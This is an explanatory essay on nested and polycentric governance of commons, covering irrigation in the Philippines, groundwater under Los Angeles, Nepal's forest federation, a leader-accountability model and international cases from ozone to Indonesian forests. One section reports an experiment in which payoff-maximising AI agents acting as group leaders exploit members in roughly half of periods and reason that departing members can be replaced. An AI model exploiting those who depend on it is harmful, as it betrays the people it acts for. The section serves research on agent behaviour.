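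The societies jointly maintained the main canal and the 100-metre brush dam that the river kept destroying. The heads of the nine societies formed a board that decided when to rebuild. The societies owed the board no money but had to supply bamboo and other materials, workers, cooks and food. The five largest societies each supplied a work team, and the other four combined to form two. The builders divided the dam into seven sections, one per team, based roughly on team size and the difficulty of the riverbed. Each team could see whether the others were keeping up, and members turned up for about 94 percent of the days they owed.

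Benefits were roughly proportional to contributions among societies, as they were among farmers. The three societies that contributed most supplied 48 percent of the labour and materials and received 55 percent of the water. The three that contributed least supplied 22 percent and received 20 percent. In a severe drought, the upstream societies agreed to let the whole flow pass for several nights, and downstream farmers came up to close the gates and guard them.

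The federation grew slowly. Two societies shared a dam in the nineteenth century, a third joined under a written agreement in 1906, and others followed one by one. The state had little role in daily enforcement, but it could provide secure legal title. In 1976, a new water code allowed only individuals and legal persons to hold water rights, so the federation registered as a corporation in 1978.

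### How nesting differs from a chain of command

In the Philippine federation, authority came from the farmers. They elected the heads, the heads ran the dam together, and the board had no control over each society's money. An army also has several levels, but a general appoints the officers, gives them orders and can dismiss them. In a forestry ministry with provincial, district and village offices, the villagers are not governing themselves if the village office only carries out orders.

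Polycentric governance is a broader idea than nesting. Vincent Ostrom (Elinor Ostrom's husband), Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren set it out in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). Reformers at the time wanted to replace the many cities and special districts around large American cities with a single metropolitan government. The paper argued instead that many formally independent centres of decision could work as a system if they took account of one another. They might compete, sign contracts, cooperate, or take their disputes to a common authority such as a court.

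These centres may be nested, but they don't have to be. A school district, a water board and a police department can serve some of the same streets without any of them being part of another, and each can cover the area that suits its task.

### Groundwater under Los Angeles

Nested and overlapping bodies came to govern the groundwater basins of southern California. Their members were mostly cities and water companies, which pumped for many households. A producer who left water in the ground risked losing it to a neighbour. Water rights also depended partly on past use, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend their claims later.

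The city of Pasadena, which pumped about half of the water in the Raymond Basin, sued the 31 other producers in 1937 after failing to negotiate a voluntary cut. A state agency then found that producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, although the basin could safely yield only 21,900. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) Nobody could predict how a judge would divide the cut, so the parties agreed to share it in proportion to their pumping. In 1944, the judge made the agreement binding on everyone, including the one company that never signed it.

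The West Basin case was harder to settle, with about 500 parties to the lawsuit, but 19 producers accounted for some 85 percent of the pumping. They adopted an interim agreement that took effect only when the holders of at least 80 percent of the rights had signed, so nobody had to cut back alone. The city of Hawthorne refused and pumped more, until a final judgment in 1961 bound it too. The case took 16 years and cost about $3 million. In the neighbouring Central Basin, around 750 people or organisations owned wells. The producers there learned from both earlier cases and had a final settlement in force four years after going to court, at a cost of about $450,000.

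One basin's success showed that a higher level of governance was needed. After producers in the West Basin reduced their pumping, water began to flow into the Central Basin, where others were still pumping heavily. No existing agency had the right powers and boundaries to deal with the problem. The producers helped draft a state law that let residents create a new kind of water district, and in 1959 voters approved one covering both basins. West Basin producers feared that the larger Central Basin would dominate the district, so they wanted each of its five electoral divisions to include land from both basins.

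The new district could tax every acre-foot that producers pumped. It used the money to buy water to refill the basins, including water injected along the coast to keep out seawater. It employed hardly any staff and paid the county to do the work. A separate official, the watermaster, checked how much each producer took and published the figures every year. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon complied. The producers paid two-thirds of the watermaster's budget and could ask the court to appoint someone else.

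The arrangement saved money. In 1985, water in the West Basin cost an average of $236 per acre-foot, including the cost of managing the basin. Replacing the groundwater with imported water would have raised the average to about $739.

Ostrom stressed that the producers designed the solution themselves, but they relied on a court that could bind holdouts, a state agency that measured the water, a legislature that let them create a taxing district, and a state subsidy for monitoring. Producers in San Bernardino County also went to court and set up a special district, but theirs covered a whole region instead of a single basin, and they were still taking too much water when she wrote. Adding a higher level may not help if its boundaries don't fit the resource.

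### Sixteen million forest users in Nepal

Nepal has nesting on a much larger scale. After the state began returning forests to villages, users in many places formed groups to manage them. The Federation of Community Forestry Users Nepal (FECOFUN) now has 23,026 of these groups, which include 3,195,323 households and about 16 million users. The federation has chapters at four levels above these groups.

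| Level | Units | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Forest user group | 23,026 | 139 households |
| Local area | 556 | 41 groups |
| District | 77 | 7 local areas |
| Province | 7 | 11 districts |
| Nation | 1 | 7 provinces |

The idea of a network came partly from forest users. In *Enhancing internal governance within a national federation of community forestry users*, Ghimire (2024) describes how members of four groups in the eastern hills asked officials in 1992 how many other groups existed and how they could share experience. Officials and a British-Nepalese aid project helped them organise a workshop, donors supported later meetings, and the federation registered in 1995. Outside money had also helped create the groups. According to Mahato and Valadaud, a new legal framework in the 1990s allowed development programmes to finance user groups throughout the country.

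The groups look after the forests, while the federation trains them, lobbies the government and helps settle disputes. Disputes that a district office cannot resolve go to a provincial or national judicial committee. An unpaid national committee of 85 people leads the federation. Each province elects four women and four men, and another 26 seats are for groups such as Indigenous peoples, Dalits, Muslims, people with disabilities and the poor. The other three members come from the committee that runs the elections. Candidates need a recommendation from their own user group.

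The user groups raise most of their money by selling forest products and services and by charging fees and fines, according to Down To Earth's *Nepal’s forest user groups are fighting climate change from the ground up*. They also receive government grants. The state decides which groups have formal standing. Even the federation admits groups without state registration only as "elementary members", according to Indufor's *Federation of Community Forestry Users Nepal (FECOFUN)*.

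The state also keeps control of the land, and its district forest office must approve each group's management plan. Many groups could not renew outdated plans, which left their forests unmanaged, according to *Advancing Legal and Policy Change* by the Rights and Resources Initiative, which supports community land rights. The federation, whose members protect more than 2.4 million hectares, won approval for six new plans covering 379 hectares in one province.

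The Philippine board could decide to rebuild its dam, but Nepal's federation has to persuade a government office to approve a forest plan. The federation shows that small groups can combine to represent 16 million people. It is weaker evidence that they can govern a resource on that scale, because the state holds much of the final authority.

### Five levels for ten billion people

In theory, nesting can extend self-governance to populations of almost any size. For example, every unit could have 100 members and send one delegate to a 100-member unit at the next level.

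| Levels | People covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 million |
| 4 | 100 million |
| 5 | 10 billion |

With no more than 100 participants in any meeting, four levels are enough for a large country, and five cover more than the world's population.

But most people can directly watch only the bottom level, where they know the other 99 members of their group and can question the delegate they elected. With four levels, each member of the top council represents a million people, and three rounds of elections separate the council from ordinary members. If the council wastes money or favours one region, ordinary members may never find out. Nepal has one national committee member for every 188,000 users.

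Indirect elections can also give a small minority control. To win a vote on the top council, a faction needs 51 of the 100 delegates. It can choose each of them if it controls 51 members of the unit below, and so on down to the groups of ordinary people. With four levels and perfectly placed supporters, it needs only 51 × 51 × 51 × 51 people, or about 6.8 million out of 100 million. With five levels, the share falls to 3.5 percent. Real factions are not spread so conveniently, but a majority at every level still need not represent a majority of the people.

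The earlier cases had some safeguards against this, which let people at the bottom check on those at the top without relying on everyone in between. In the Philippines, the shareholders worked on the dam themselves, so they could see what the board was doing. In California, voters elected the replenishment district's board directly, and the watermaster's reports let any producer compare what the others had pumped.

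### How large a group can hold its leader to account?

Even at a single level, a leader may become less accountable as the group grows. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, modelled people who let a leader decide for them in return for sharing a fixed cost. The leader can exploit a member for private gain, but that member may then leave, which raises everyone else's share. One departure raises the leader's share from a fifth to a quarter in a group of five, but hardly changes it in a group of 100.

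In this model, the threat of leaving keeps the leader honest only if

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L ÷ (d(1 − δ^L)).

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of people in the group, including the leader.
- κ is the fixed cost of running the group for one round, which everyone shares equally.
- d is what the leader gains in each round from exploiting one member.
- L is the number of rounds for which members are bound before they can leave.
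- δ is the probability that the interaction continues after each round, so δ^L is the probability that it continues after L rounds.
- α is the probability that an exploited member finds out and leaves at the first opportunity.

The formula compares the leader's early gain from dishonesty with a later loss. The leader collects d in each of the L rounds, which is worth d(1 − δ^L) ÷ (1 − δ) after allowing for the chance that the interaction ends early. If the member leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises from κ ÷ m to κ ÷ (m − 1), an increase of κ ÷ (m(m − 1)) in every later round. The expected loss is therefore ακδ^L ÷ (m(m − 1)(1 − δ)). The leader does at least as well by being honest when this loss is at least as large as the gain.

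The table shows the largest group that can hold its leader to account when κ = 100, δ = 0.9 and d = 1.

| When members can leave | Half of exploited members leave (α = 0.5) | All exploited members leave (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| After every round | 21 | 30 |
| After every fifth round | 9 | 12 |

Binding members for longer does more damage here than poor detection does. All of these groups have far fewer than 100 members, and smaller units require more levels. Covering 100 million people takes seven levels with units of 21 and nine levels with units of nine. Making each leader more accountable to the unit below therefore puts more levels between ordinary members and the top.

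These numbers depend on the invented values, and the model omits much of what keeps leaders honest in a real commons. A farmer in Valencia cannot move his land to another canal, but he and his neighbours can vote out a syndic. The model has no elections, and its members leave one at a time. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that audits, legal penalties, reputation or a joint walkout could make larger groups accountable. They also cite an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed a single coalition that included everyone when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed many more, much smaller coalitions.

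### Thirty AI agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tested the model with 30 GPT-6 Luna agents, each instructed to maximise its own payoff. Five runs began with one leader in charge of all 30 agents, and five began with every agent alone. Each run had 20 periods of five rounds, and agents could change groups only between periods. Exploited members had to leave at the end of the period. With the values they chose, groups of three to seven would be large enough to be worth joining and small enough to keep the leader from exploiting members.

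The agents did not settle into such groups. At least two groups of the right size existed at once in 117 of the 200 periods, but groups kept growing, leaders exploited members, members left, and groups formed again. One group grew to 14 agents. After the first period, leaders exploited members 53 percent of the time in runs that began with one leader and 42 percent of the time in runs that began with independent agents.

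Leaders also captured 92 percent of the gains from sharing costs when the agents began alone, and 104 percent when they began under one leader. In the second case, the other members together did worse than if they had stayed independent.

The formula fails here mainly because it assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. In the simulations, new members could join, and former members might be allowed back. The researchers gave 1,988 of the same decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, which started exploiting at least one more member in 42 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for Luna. Where only Sol chose exploitation, its explanations emphasised that the group could soon replace anyone who left. Even in groups of three to seven, Luna started exploiting at least one more member in 21 percent of decisions and Sol in 31 percent. Both did so more often in larger groups, as the theory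 suggests.

Agents told to care only about their own payoff are a poor guide to how villagers with friends and reputations behave. The groups also had no federation above them, so the experiment tests competition between leaders rather than nesting. Still, it shows that a choice of leaders protects members very little if leaders can easily replace the people they drive away.

### Local and global punishment

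Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco (2013) compared local and global enforcement in *A Bottom-up Institutional Approach to Cooperative Governance of Risky Commons*. In their model, players meet in small groups, and each group needs enough contributions to avoid a likely disaster. A player can free-ride, contribute, or contribute and also help pay for an institution that fines free-riders. The institution exists only if enough players pay for it. Over time, players tend to copy those doing better.

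When each group could set up its own institution, cooperation became widespread, especially when players thought the risk of disaster was low. A single institution for the whole population improved cooperation only slightly, if at all. One likely reason is that a few willing people can start a local institution, while a global one needs support from many more people at once.

The result supports starting small, but each group in the model can prevent its own disaster, as a village can for its pasture. If everyone depends on the same resource, a group that enforces its rules perfectly can still suffer because other groups don't enforce theirs.

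### Who has power among many centres?

A system of many independent bodies can appear to spread power more evenly than it does. Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in *The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance* (2019) that research on polycentric systems had paid too little attention to power. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane make a related criticism, that polycentric governance can be inefficient, opaque and undemocratic. Hagen and Crombez reply that linked institutions can provide fair representation, monitoring and penalties where a single global body cannot.

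Evidence from California partly supports both sides. The West Basin's interim agreement needed the support of those holding 80 percent of the water rights, not of 80 percent of the producers. The 19 largest producers could have brought it into force without any of the other 480 or so, if their rights roughly matched their pumping. This rule was a practical way to reduce pumping quickly, but it gave small producers little say.

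On the other hand, having several agencies helped the replenishment district when its only supplier of imported water changed its prices in 1966. The district bargained without success, then arranged to buy reclaimed water from another agency. By 1987 it was paying about $8 per acre-foot for reclaimed water and $153 for imported water. A household that disliked its water company had no comparable choice, so competition between the agencies mainly helped those able to bargain with them.

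A Ugandan team from the Environment for Development research network visited Nepal and praised the number of women leading user groups, but listed elite capture among the groups' main problems. The federation reserves seats for women, Dalits and the poor, which makes it harder for one kind of person to fill the national committee. But candidates still need a recommendation from their user group, which a few powerful families may control.

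## What has happened with resources that span nations or the world?

The nested systems in the Philippines, California and Nepal each lie within one country, where a court or parliament can impose rules on people who refuse to cooperate. No court has that power over every country that fishes the Atlantic or burns coal. In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) tested the design principles on five very large resources, three of which cross national borders.

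The first is the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty in force since 1989, governments phase out the chemicals that destroy it, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. About 60 million people in eight countries live in the Rhine's drainage basin, and an international commission set up by a 1963 treaty works to reduce the river's pollution. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park covers about 345,000 square kilometres off the Australian coast. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose members are mostly governments, limits catches of Atlantic bluefin tuna, which fetches high prices in Japan. Indonesia has the world's third-largest tropical forest. A dictatorship controlled the forest until 1998, when the country became a democracy and gave its districts much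 more power.

Fleischman and colleagues looked for the eleven conditions in each case and asked whether those conditions had affected the outcome. In the table, an asterisk means the researchers saw no clear effect, and "replaced" means something else served the same purpose as the condition.

| Condition | Ozone layer | Rhine | Barrier Reef | Bluefin tuna | Indonesian forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
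| 1A User boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| 1B Resource boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| 2A Local fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| 2B Proportion | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes* | No |
| 3 Collective choice | Yes | No* | No* | No | No, then growing |
| 4A Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Weak |
| 4B Accountable monitors | Replaced | Replaced | No* | Weak | No, then growing |
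| 5 Graduated sanctions | Never used | Factories only | Yes | Weak or none | Weak or none |
| 6 Dispute settlement | Replaced | Replaced | Yes | No | Replaced |
| 7 Right to organise | Replaced | Yes | No* | Replaced | Weak |
| 8 Nesting | Yes* | Yes | Little* | Yes* | No, then growing |
| Outcome by 2014 | Partly better | Partly better | Partly better | Still declining | Still declining |

### Which principles held up

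Boundaries and monitoring of the resource helped explain the outcome in all five cases. The three resources that improved had strong scientific monitoring, and officials used the results to change the rules. On the Rhine, large companies reported their own discharges and faced penalties, and their pollution fell. Farmers faced neither monitoring nor penalties, and the commission had much less success reducing the nitrogen that washes off their fields.

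Rules that suited the resource (2A) were also associated with success. In 2004, the reef's managers extended the area closed to fishing from 4 to 34 percent of the park to protect important habitats, and numbers of the targeted fish rose. ICCAT managed bluefin as separate eastern and western stocks, but its boundary between them did not match where the fish swam.

Proportion (2B) mattered most for pollution, because an upstream polluter can escape the harm entirely. In both pollution cases, governments broke a deadlock by dividing the burden differently. One such deal concerned salt in the Rhine from French potash mines. Under a 1976 convention, the Netherlands, which is downstream, agreed to pay 34 percent of the cost of keeping the salt out of the river, while France paid 30 percent.

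Accountable monitors (4B), which had the best record in small communities, had no clear support in any of the five cases. The right to organise (7) had support in only one. In their conclusion, Fleischman and colleagues list graduated sanctions among the strongly supported principles, but they found no specific evidence that these sanctions had influenced the outcome in any case.

Nesting (8), the one principle meant for large systems, did not distinguish the successes from the failures. The Rhine commission and ICCAT both place national rules within an international treaty, yet the river became cleaner while the eastern tuna declined. The reef improved under fairly centralised management. In Indonesia, deforestation fell after power moved to the districts, but an economic crisis happened at the same time, and the fall did not last. According to the paper's discussion, both failures lacked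 nesting, but this contradicts the paper's coding of the tuna case.

Five cases are too few to establish how much each of eleven conditions matters, and Fleischman and colleagues offer their findings as hypotheses. They chose the cases partly because they already knew them. They also note that their conclusions about group size depend on who is counted as a member of the group. In the ozone and Rhine cases, the parties are governments and companies, rather than the millions of people who own refrigerators or live beside the river. These successes show that a few dozen organisations can reach an agreement that protects a very large population, but they are much weaker evidence that the population can govern itself.

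### Who did the users' work

Government agencies did most of the monitoring. The reef's managers consult fishers but make the final decisions, and ordinary Australian courts try people who break the rules. The government paid more than A$250 million to businesses that lost income because the closed areas were enlarged. Its agencies answer to fishers only indirectly, through elections in which most voters have never fished the reef. Fleischman and colleagues suggest that fishers mostly comply because they see the system as legitimate and awareness campaigns have encouraged them to care for the reef.

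On the Rhine, environmental groups, waterworks, farmers' associations and industrial groups all helped monitor pollution. A downstream waterworks has a reason to watch the factories upstream, much like a Valencian farmer waiting for his turn to irrigate, because it has to clean whatever they put in the river. So even when users no longer control monitoring directly, it can still be done by people with a stake in the result.

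Scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer, explained it to the public and argued for a solution. They did similar work on the reef. After decades of research on tuna, governments still argued over how the two stocks were related, and they often ignored or manipulated advice on catches. Fleischman and colleagues could not explain why politicians accepted scientific advice on ozone and the reef but resisted it on tuna.

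Campaign groups pressed negotiators to act on the Rhine and the ozone layer, and after 1998 they also began to monitor logging in Indonesia. Such groups may have mattered more in these cases than in a village because the people who profited most from a resource were often the worst at protecting it. Dependence on a pasture or canal gave people in Ostrom's cases a reason to look after it, but in four of these five large-scale cases dependence encouraged overuse, largely because industries or governments that relied on the income resisted limits.

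These substitutes weaken the case for calling the successes self-governance. Herders in Törbel could change the grazing rules at a meeting. Australian fishers have a vote and a right to be consulted, but they cannot change the fishing rules at a meeting of fishers. The reef's recovery shows that a large resource can improve without principle 3, so it is not evidence that the principle works at that scale.

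### Ozone, the Rhine and the reef since 2014

The ozone layer is recovering. A 2022 UN-backed scientific assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2025, the American agencies NASA and NOAA ranked that year's Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992.

The treaty also survived a serious breach. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Matt Rigby and colleagues used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The scientists who caught the breach neither used CFCs nor answered to those who did, which supports the paper's finding on monitors.

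On the Rhine, the old division between factories and scattered sources of pollution remains. In 2020, ministers adopted a goal of cutting traces of medicines, pesticides and industrial chemicals by at least 30 percent by 2040. The reef's managers can close areas to fishing, but they cannot control the water's temperature. In 2025, the Australian Institute of Marine Science reported that hard coral cover had fallen by 14 to 31 percent in a year in each of the reef's three regions, mainly because of mass bleaching in hot water. Fleischman and colleagues had already named climate change as a reason why coral was declining while fish recovered, and the later losses support that explanation.

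### Bluefin tuna recovered

The ICCAT scientists' summary *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* estimates the 2007 bluefin catch in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean at about 61,000 tonnes, including about 28,000 tonnes they added for unreported fishing. The catch fell to about 9,800 tonnes by 2011. In 2024 it was back up to 39,426 tonnes, just under the legal limit of 40,570.

Assessments in 2021 and 2022 found that neither tuna stock was suffering overfishing. The result for the western stock is fairly secure, because fishing pressure was estimated at 53 percent of the reference level, with a range of 49 to 58 percent. The central estimate for the eastern stock was 81 percent, but the range ran from 48 to 162 percent, so overfishing remained possible. These figures measure fishing pressure and do not show that tuna are as numerous as they were before industrial fishing.

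Several rules changed between the collapse and the recovery. ICCAT cut the eastern catch limit to 12,900 tonnes by 2011, put observers on large fishing vessels and required documents that track the catch from boat to market. Campaigners added pressure, and in 2010 Monaco proposed an international trade ban, which other governments rejected. In 2022, ICCAT adopted a formula that converts measures of abundance into catch limits. In simulations using the formula, both stocks had a 60 percent chance of avoiding overfishing and staying at a healthy size over 30 years.

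The recovery largely supports the paper's reading. Monitoring and fit had been weak in the tuna case, and the stock recovered after both improved. Fishers did not gain control over the rules or the monitors, and the basic structure of national rules within a treaty stayed the same. Several good spawning years may also have contributed to the recovery.

Researchers have since filled part of the gap in knowledge that Fleischman and colleagues described. They can now use DNA to find closely related tuna among those caught. The more often relatives turn up, the fewer breeding adults there probably are. The new data raised the estimated size of the western stock in 2016 from about 70 percent to about 100 percent of the level that would support the largest sustainable catch.

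Bargaining still affects the catch limits. For 2026 to 2028, the scientists offered governments two options: 48,403 tonnes in the east with 2,568 in the west, or 45,191 in the east with 2,963 in the west. Governments chose the higher eastern figure but set the western limit at 3,081.6 tonnes, above both options (ICCAT, 2025). Negotiating bluefin quotas also delayed other work, according to ISSF's *Mixed Results at ICCAT 2025* (2025), a review by a seafood sustainability foundation, and many reforms to monitoring and accountability were postponed to 2026 or later.

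### Indonesia's forests did not

Deforestation in Indonesia fell and then rose again. Indonesia lost more than a million hectares of forest in 2016 and about 229,000 in 2021, according to Arab News' *Environmentalists on alert as Indonesia records highest forest loss in years*. *Deforestation status in Indonesia 2025* (2026), by the environmental group Auriga Nusantara, reports a loss of 261,575 hectares in 2024 and 433,751 in 2025, an increase of 66 percent. The group's figures include temporary clearing, which the government's do not.

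National policy helps explain both changes. Mongabay's *Indonesia’s deforestation surges 66% in 2025, reversing years of decline* (2026) attributes part of the earlier fall to forest protection under President Joko Widodo. In his second term, a new law removed the requirement to keep at least 30 percent of each region under forest. His successor, Prabowo Subianto, set aside 20.6 million hectares for food, energy and water projects, where 18 percent of the 2025 losses occurred. Over the same period, renewed federal enforcement in Brazil helped bring deforestation in the Amazon down for three years in a row.

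This reversal complicates the paper's finding on monitoring. Auriga can detect clearings as small as a quarter of a hectare by satellite, checks many of them on the ground and publishes its maps. People can see forest loss in far more detail than they could under the dictatorship, yet losses have risen. Satellite monitoring cannot stop clearing that the government allows. The Forestry Ministry manages the land where 71 percent of the loss occurred, and 44 percent of the total loss was inside state-licensed concessions.

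The case also suggests that the right to organise matters more than the five-case comparison implied. The government reclassified 486,939 hectares of forest in South Papua as non-forest land, which made it legally available for clearing. Indigenous communities say that nobody consulted them and that the area overlaps with forests they had long claimed under customary law. Australian fishers can do without the right to write their own rules as long as the state protects the reef, but communities without secure rights have little means of stopping a state that opens a forest to clearing.

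In October 2026, senior Indonesian officials promised that future food and biofuel crops would use degraded land instead of forest. Six weeks later, the campaign group Mighty Earth used satellite images to show that 2,633 hectares had been cleared inside one sugar concession since the announcement. *Papua forest clearing tests Indonesia's deforestation pledge* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reported that the Forestry Ministry could not confirm whether all of that land was still legally forest, and that it left questions about existing concessions to other ministries. Fires had also burned nearly 2.9 million hectares of the country by November (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia forest fires burned through nearly 2.9 million hectares*, 2026), although burned land is not always forest.

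### Why ozone was easier

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the international cases, and it had several advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could control the chemicals at a few factories without monitoring everyone who owned a refrigerator. DuPont took part in the early negotiations, and new substitutes made the industry less dependent on CFCs.

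The United States also had a strong reason to act first. A government analysis in the 1980s found that a phase-out would prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile for the country even if no others joined. This is Olson's exception, in which one member of a group has a large enough stake to provide the benefit alone.

Poorer countries had less to gain from phasing out CFCs and more reason to delay. The Montreal Protocol gave them about ten extra years, and from 1991 richer countries paid into a fund that covered much of their costs. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million.

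Finally, the treaty restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. Such a measure can change a government's decision. In an invented example, giving up CFCs costs each country 3 and brings it a benefit of 1. Each country also benefits from other countries' restraint, but it gets that benefit whether or not it joins, so staying out is better by 2. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, staying out also brings a loss that grows as more countries join. When all the others have joined, that loss is 5, and joining is better by 3.

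| Share of other countries that have joined | Trade lost by staying out | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | No |
| 40% | 2 | Equal |
| 60% | 3 | Yes |

Once membership passes 40 percent, every country does better by joining. A payment of 1 to each new member lowers that threshold to 20 percent. The treaty could take effect only when countries responsible for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, much as the West Basin agreement needed the consent of the holders of 80 percent of the water rights.

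Fleischman and colleagues note that compliance with the treaty is high even though its trade sanctions have never been used. This is weak evidence that sanctions don't matter, because countries may have joined or complied for fear of losing trade.

### Ostrom's case for climate action at many levels

Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, steelworks, farms and burning forests in every country, so no treaty can control them by regulating a few dozen factories. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), written for the World Bank, and a related 2010 article, Ostrom argued that households, cities, regions and companies should cut emissions without waiting for governments to agree on a global treaty, and that their efforts would make such a treaty more likely to work.

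Her first reason was that many emissions cuts bring local benefits. Insulating a house lowers the heating bill, and replacing a coal-fired power station gives its neighbours cleaner air. A city of one million people might, for example, be able to spend $50 million on a measure that prevents $80 million of climate damage worldwide. The city has one eight-thousandth of the world's population, so if the damage were spread evenly, its share of the benefit would be $10,000. That is too little for the city to act for the climate alone. But if the measure also saves residents $60 million in fuel and medical bills, it is worth doing even if no other city follows.

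Local benefits can justify many climate measures, but not those whose benefits go mainly to people elsewhere. In the same example, if local savings were only $30 million, the measure would still bring $110 million of benefits worldwide at a cost of $50 million, but the city would lose almost $20 million by adopting it.

Ostrom's other reasons were learning and trust. If many cities try different policies, they can copy what works and drop what fails. People are also more willing to limit their own emissions if they see others doing the same, and a neighbour's solar panels are easier to see than a foreign government's compliance with a treaty. *Ostrom and the Global Commons*, by Dorsch and Flachsland, treats learning and trust as central to her approach, and her design principles as only partly applicable to the climate.

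### What cities, regions and companies have achieved

Emissions trading provides some of the best regional evidence. In the European Union's system, power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the number of permits is limited. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) estimated that the system prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of what would otherwise have occurred, even though permits were cheap. The average yearly reduction was equal to about 0.2 percent of the world's current annual emissions.

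A group of northeastern American states introduced a similar system for power stations in 2009, when there was no national one. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff (2015) found that emissions there would have been 24 percent higher without it. They separated its effect from the effects of the recession and cheap natural gas, which also reduced emissions.

The evidence on cities is weaker. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020) examined 1,066 European cities that had joined a voluntary climate agreement and found that about 60 percent were on track to meet their targets for 2020. These cities had chosen to join and to report their emissions, so they were probably more committed than most. National policies, such as those for cleaner electricity, would also have lowered emissions in cities that did nothing.

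Companies often face little consequence for missing a climate target. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) found that, of 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020, 9 percent had missed their target and another 31 percent had stopped reporting on it. The failures drew hardly any press coverage and no clear reaction from investors. A company can often drop a climate target without anyone outside noticing, whereas a neighbour in Törbel would notice and remember a broken promise to limit a herd.

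### The gap between pledges and targets

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target for cutting emissions, and the treaty has no penalty for missing it. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these targets each year with the cuts needed to limit warming. Its October 2026 report concludes that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C, at least temporarily. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025 and would have to fall by 45 percent by 2035 to keep the overshoot as small as possible. It also reports that current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent, even if every government kept its promise.

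The pledges therefore cover between a quarter and a third of the cut needed for that goal. The remaining gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, or 6 billion for the weaker goal of staying below 2°C, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that fully meeting current commitments would lower that only to 2.6°C.

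Climate Action Tracker's separate analysis, *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), reached similar results. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. It finds that progress has stalled for five years because setbacks in some countries have cancelled out advances in others. The small difference between the two projections suggests that the main problem is weak targets rather than governments' failure to meet them.

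Emissions are still growing, but there are some signs of progress. Growth slowed from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent a year from 2016. UNEP also finds that climate policies have reduced emissions and that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

### Objections to relying on many small efforts

Free-riding remains possible at every level because everyone shares the same atmosphere. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and the remaining members had no agreed way to penalise it for leaving. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. Cheap insulation and clean power do not solve this problem, because a free-rider can adopt the measures that pay for themselves locally and leave the more expensive cuts to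 others.

Emissions can also move elsewhere, which economists call leakage. When the northeastern states made their own power stations pay for emissions, utilities had a reason to buy electricity from neighbouring states that did not charge. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff (2018) estimated that increased emissions in nearby states offset about half of the reduction. The system still produced a net cut, but measuring only the participating states would have made it look about twice as large. The villagers in the Ugandan monitoring trial may have caused similar leakage when they cut wood in less closely watched forest.

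Ostrom acknowledged both problems. She also listed inconsistent policies, unreliable certification of emissions cuts and attempts to game the rules among the weaknesses of action at many levels. She replied that the alternative had the same problems. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries only, the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 percent. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and escaped the penalty.

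This reply is a persuasive argument against waiting for a treaty before acting locally, but it does not show that local action can replace a treaty. Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, though falling solar and wind prices could explain much of the slowdown, and we can't know how emissions would have grown if the world had kept to Kyoto's approach.

The need for unanimity still slows global negotiations. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the November 2026 UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended without agreement on its main political text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write for an advocacy network that often sides with developing countries, so they present one side of the dispute. Governments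 adopted separate decisions on finance, adaptation and technology, which suggests that they can agree on parts of the problem when a single package fails.

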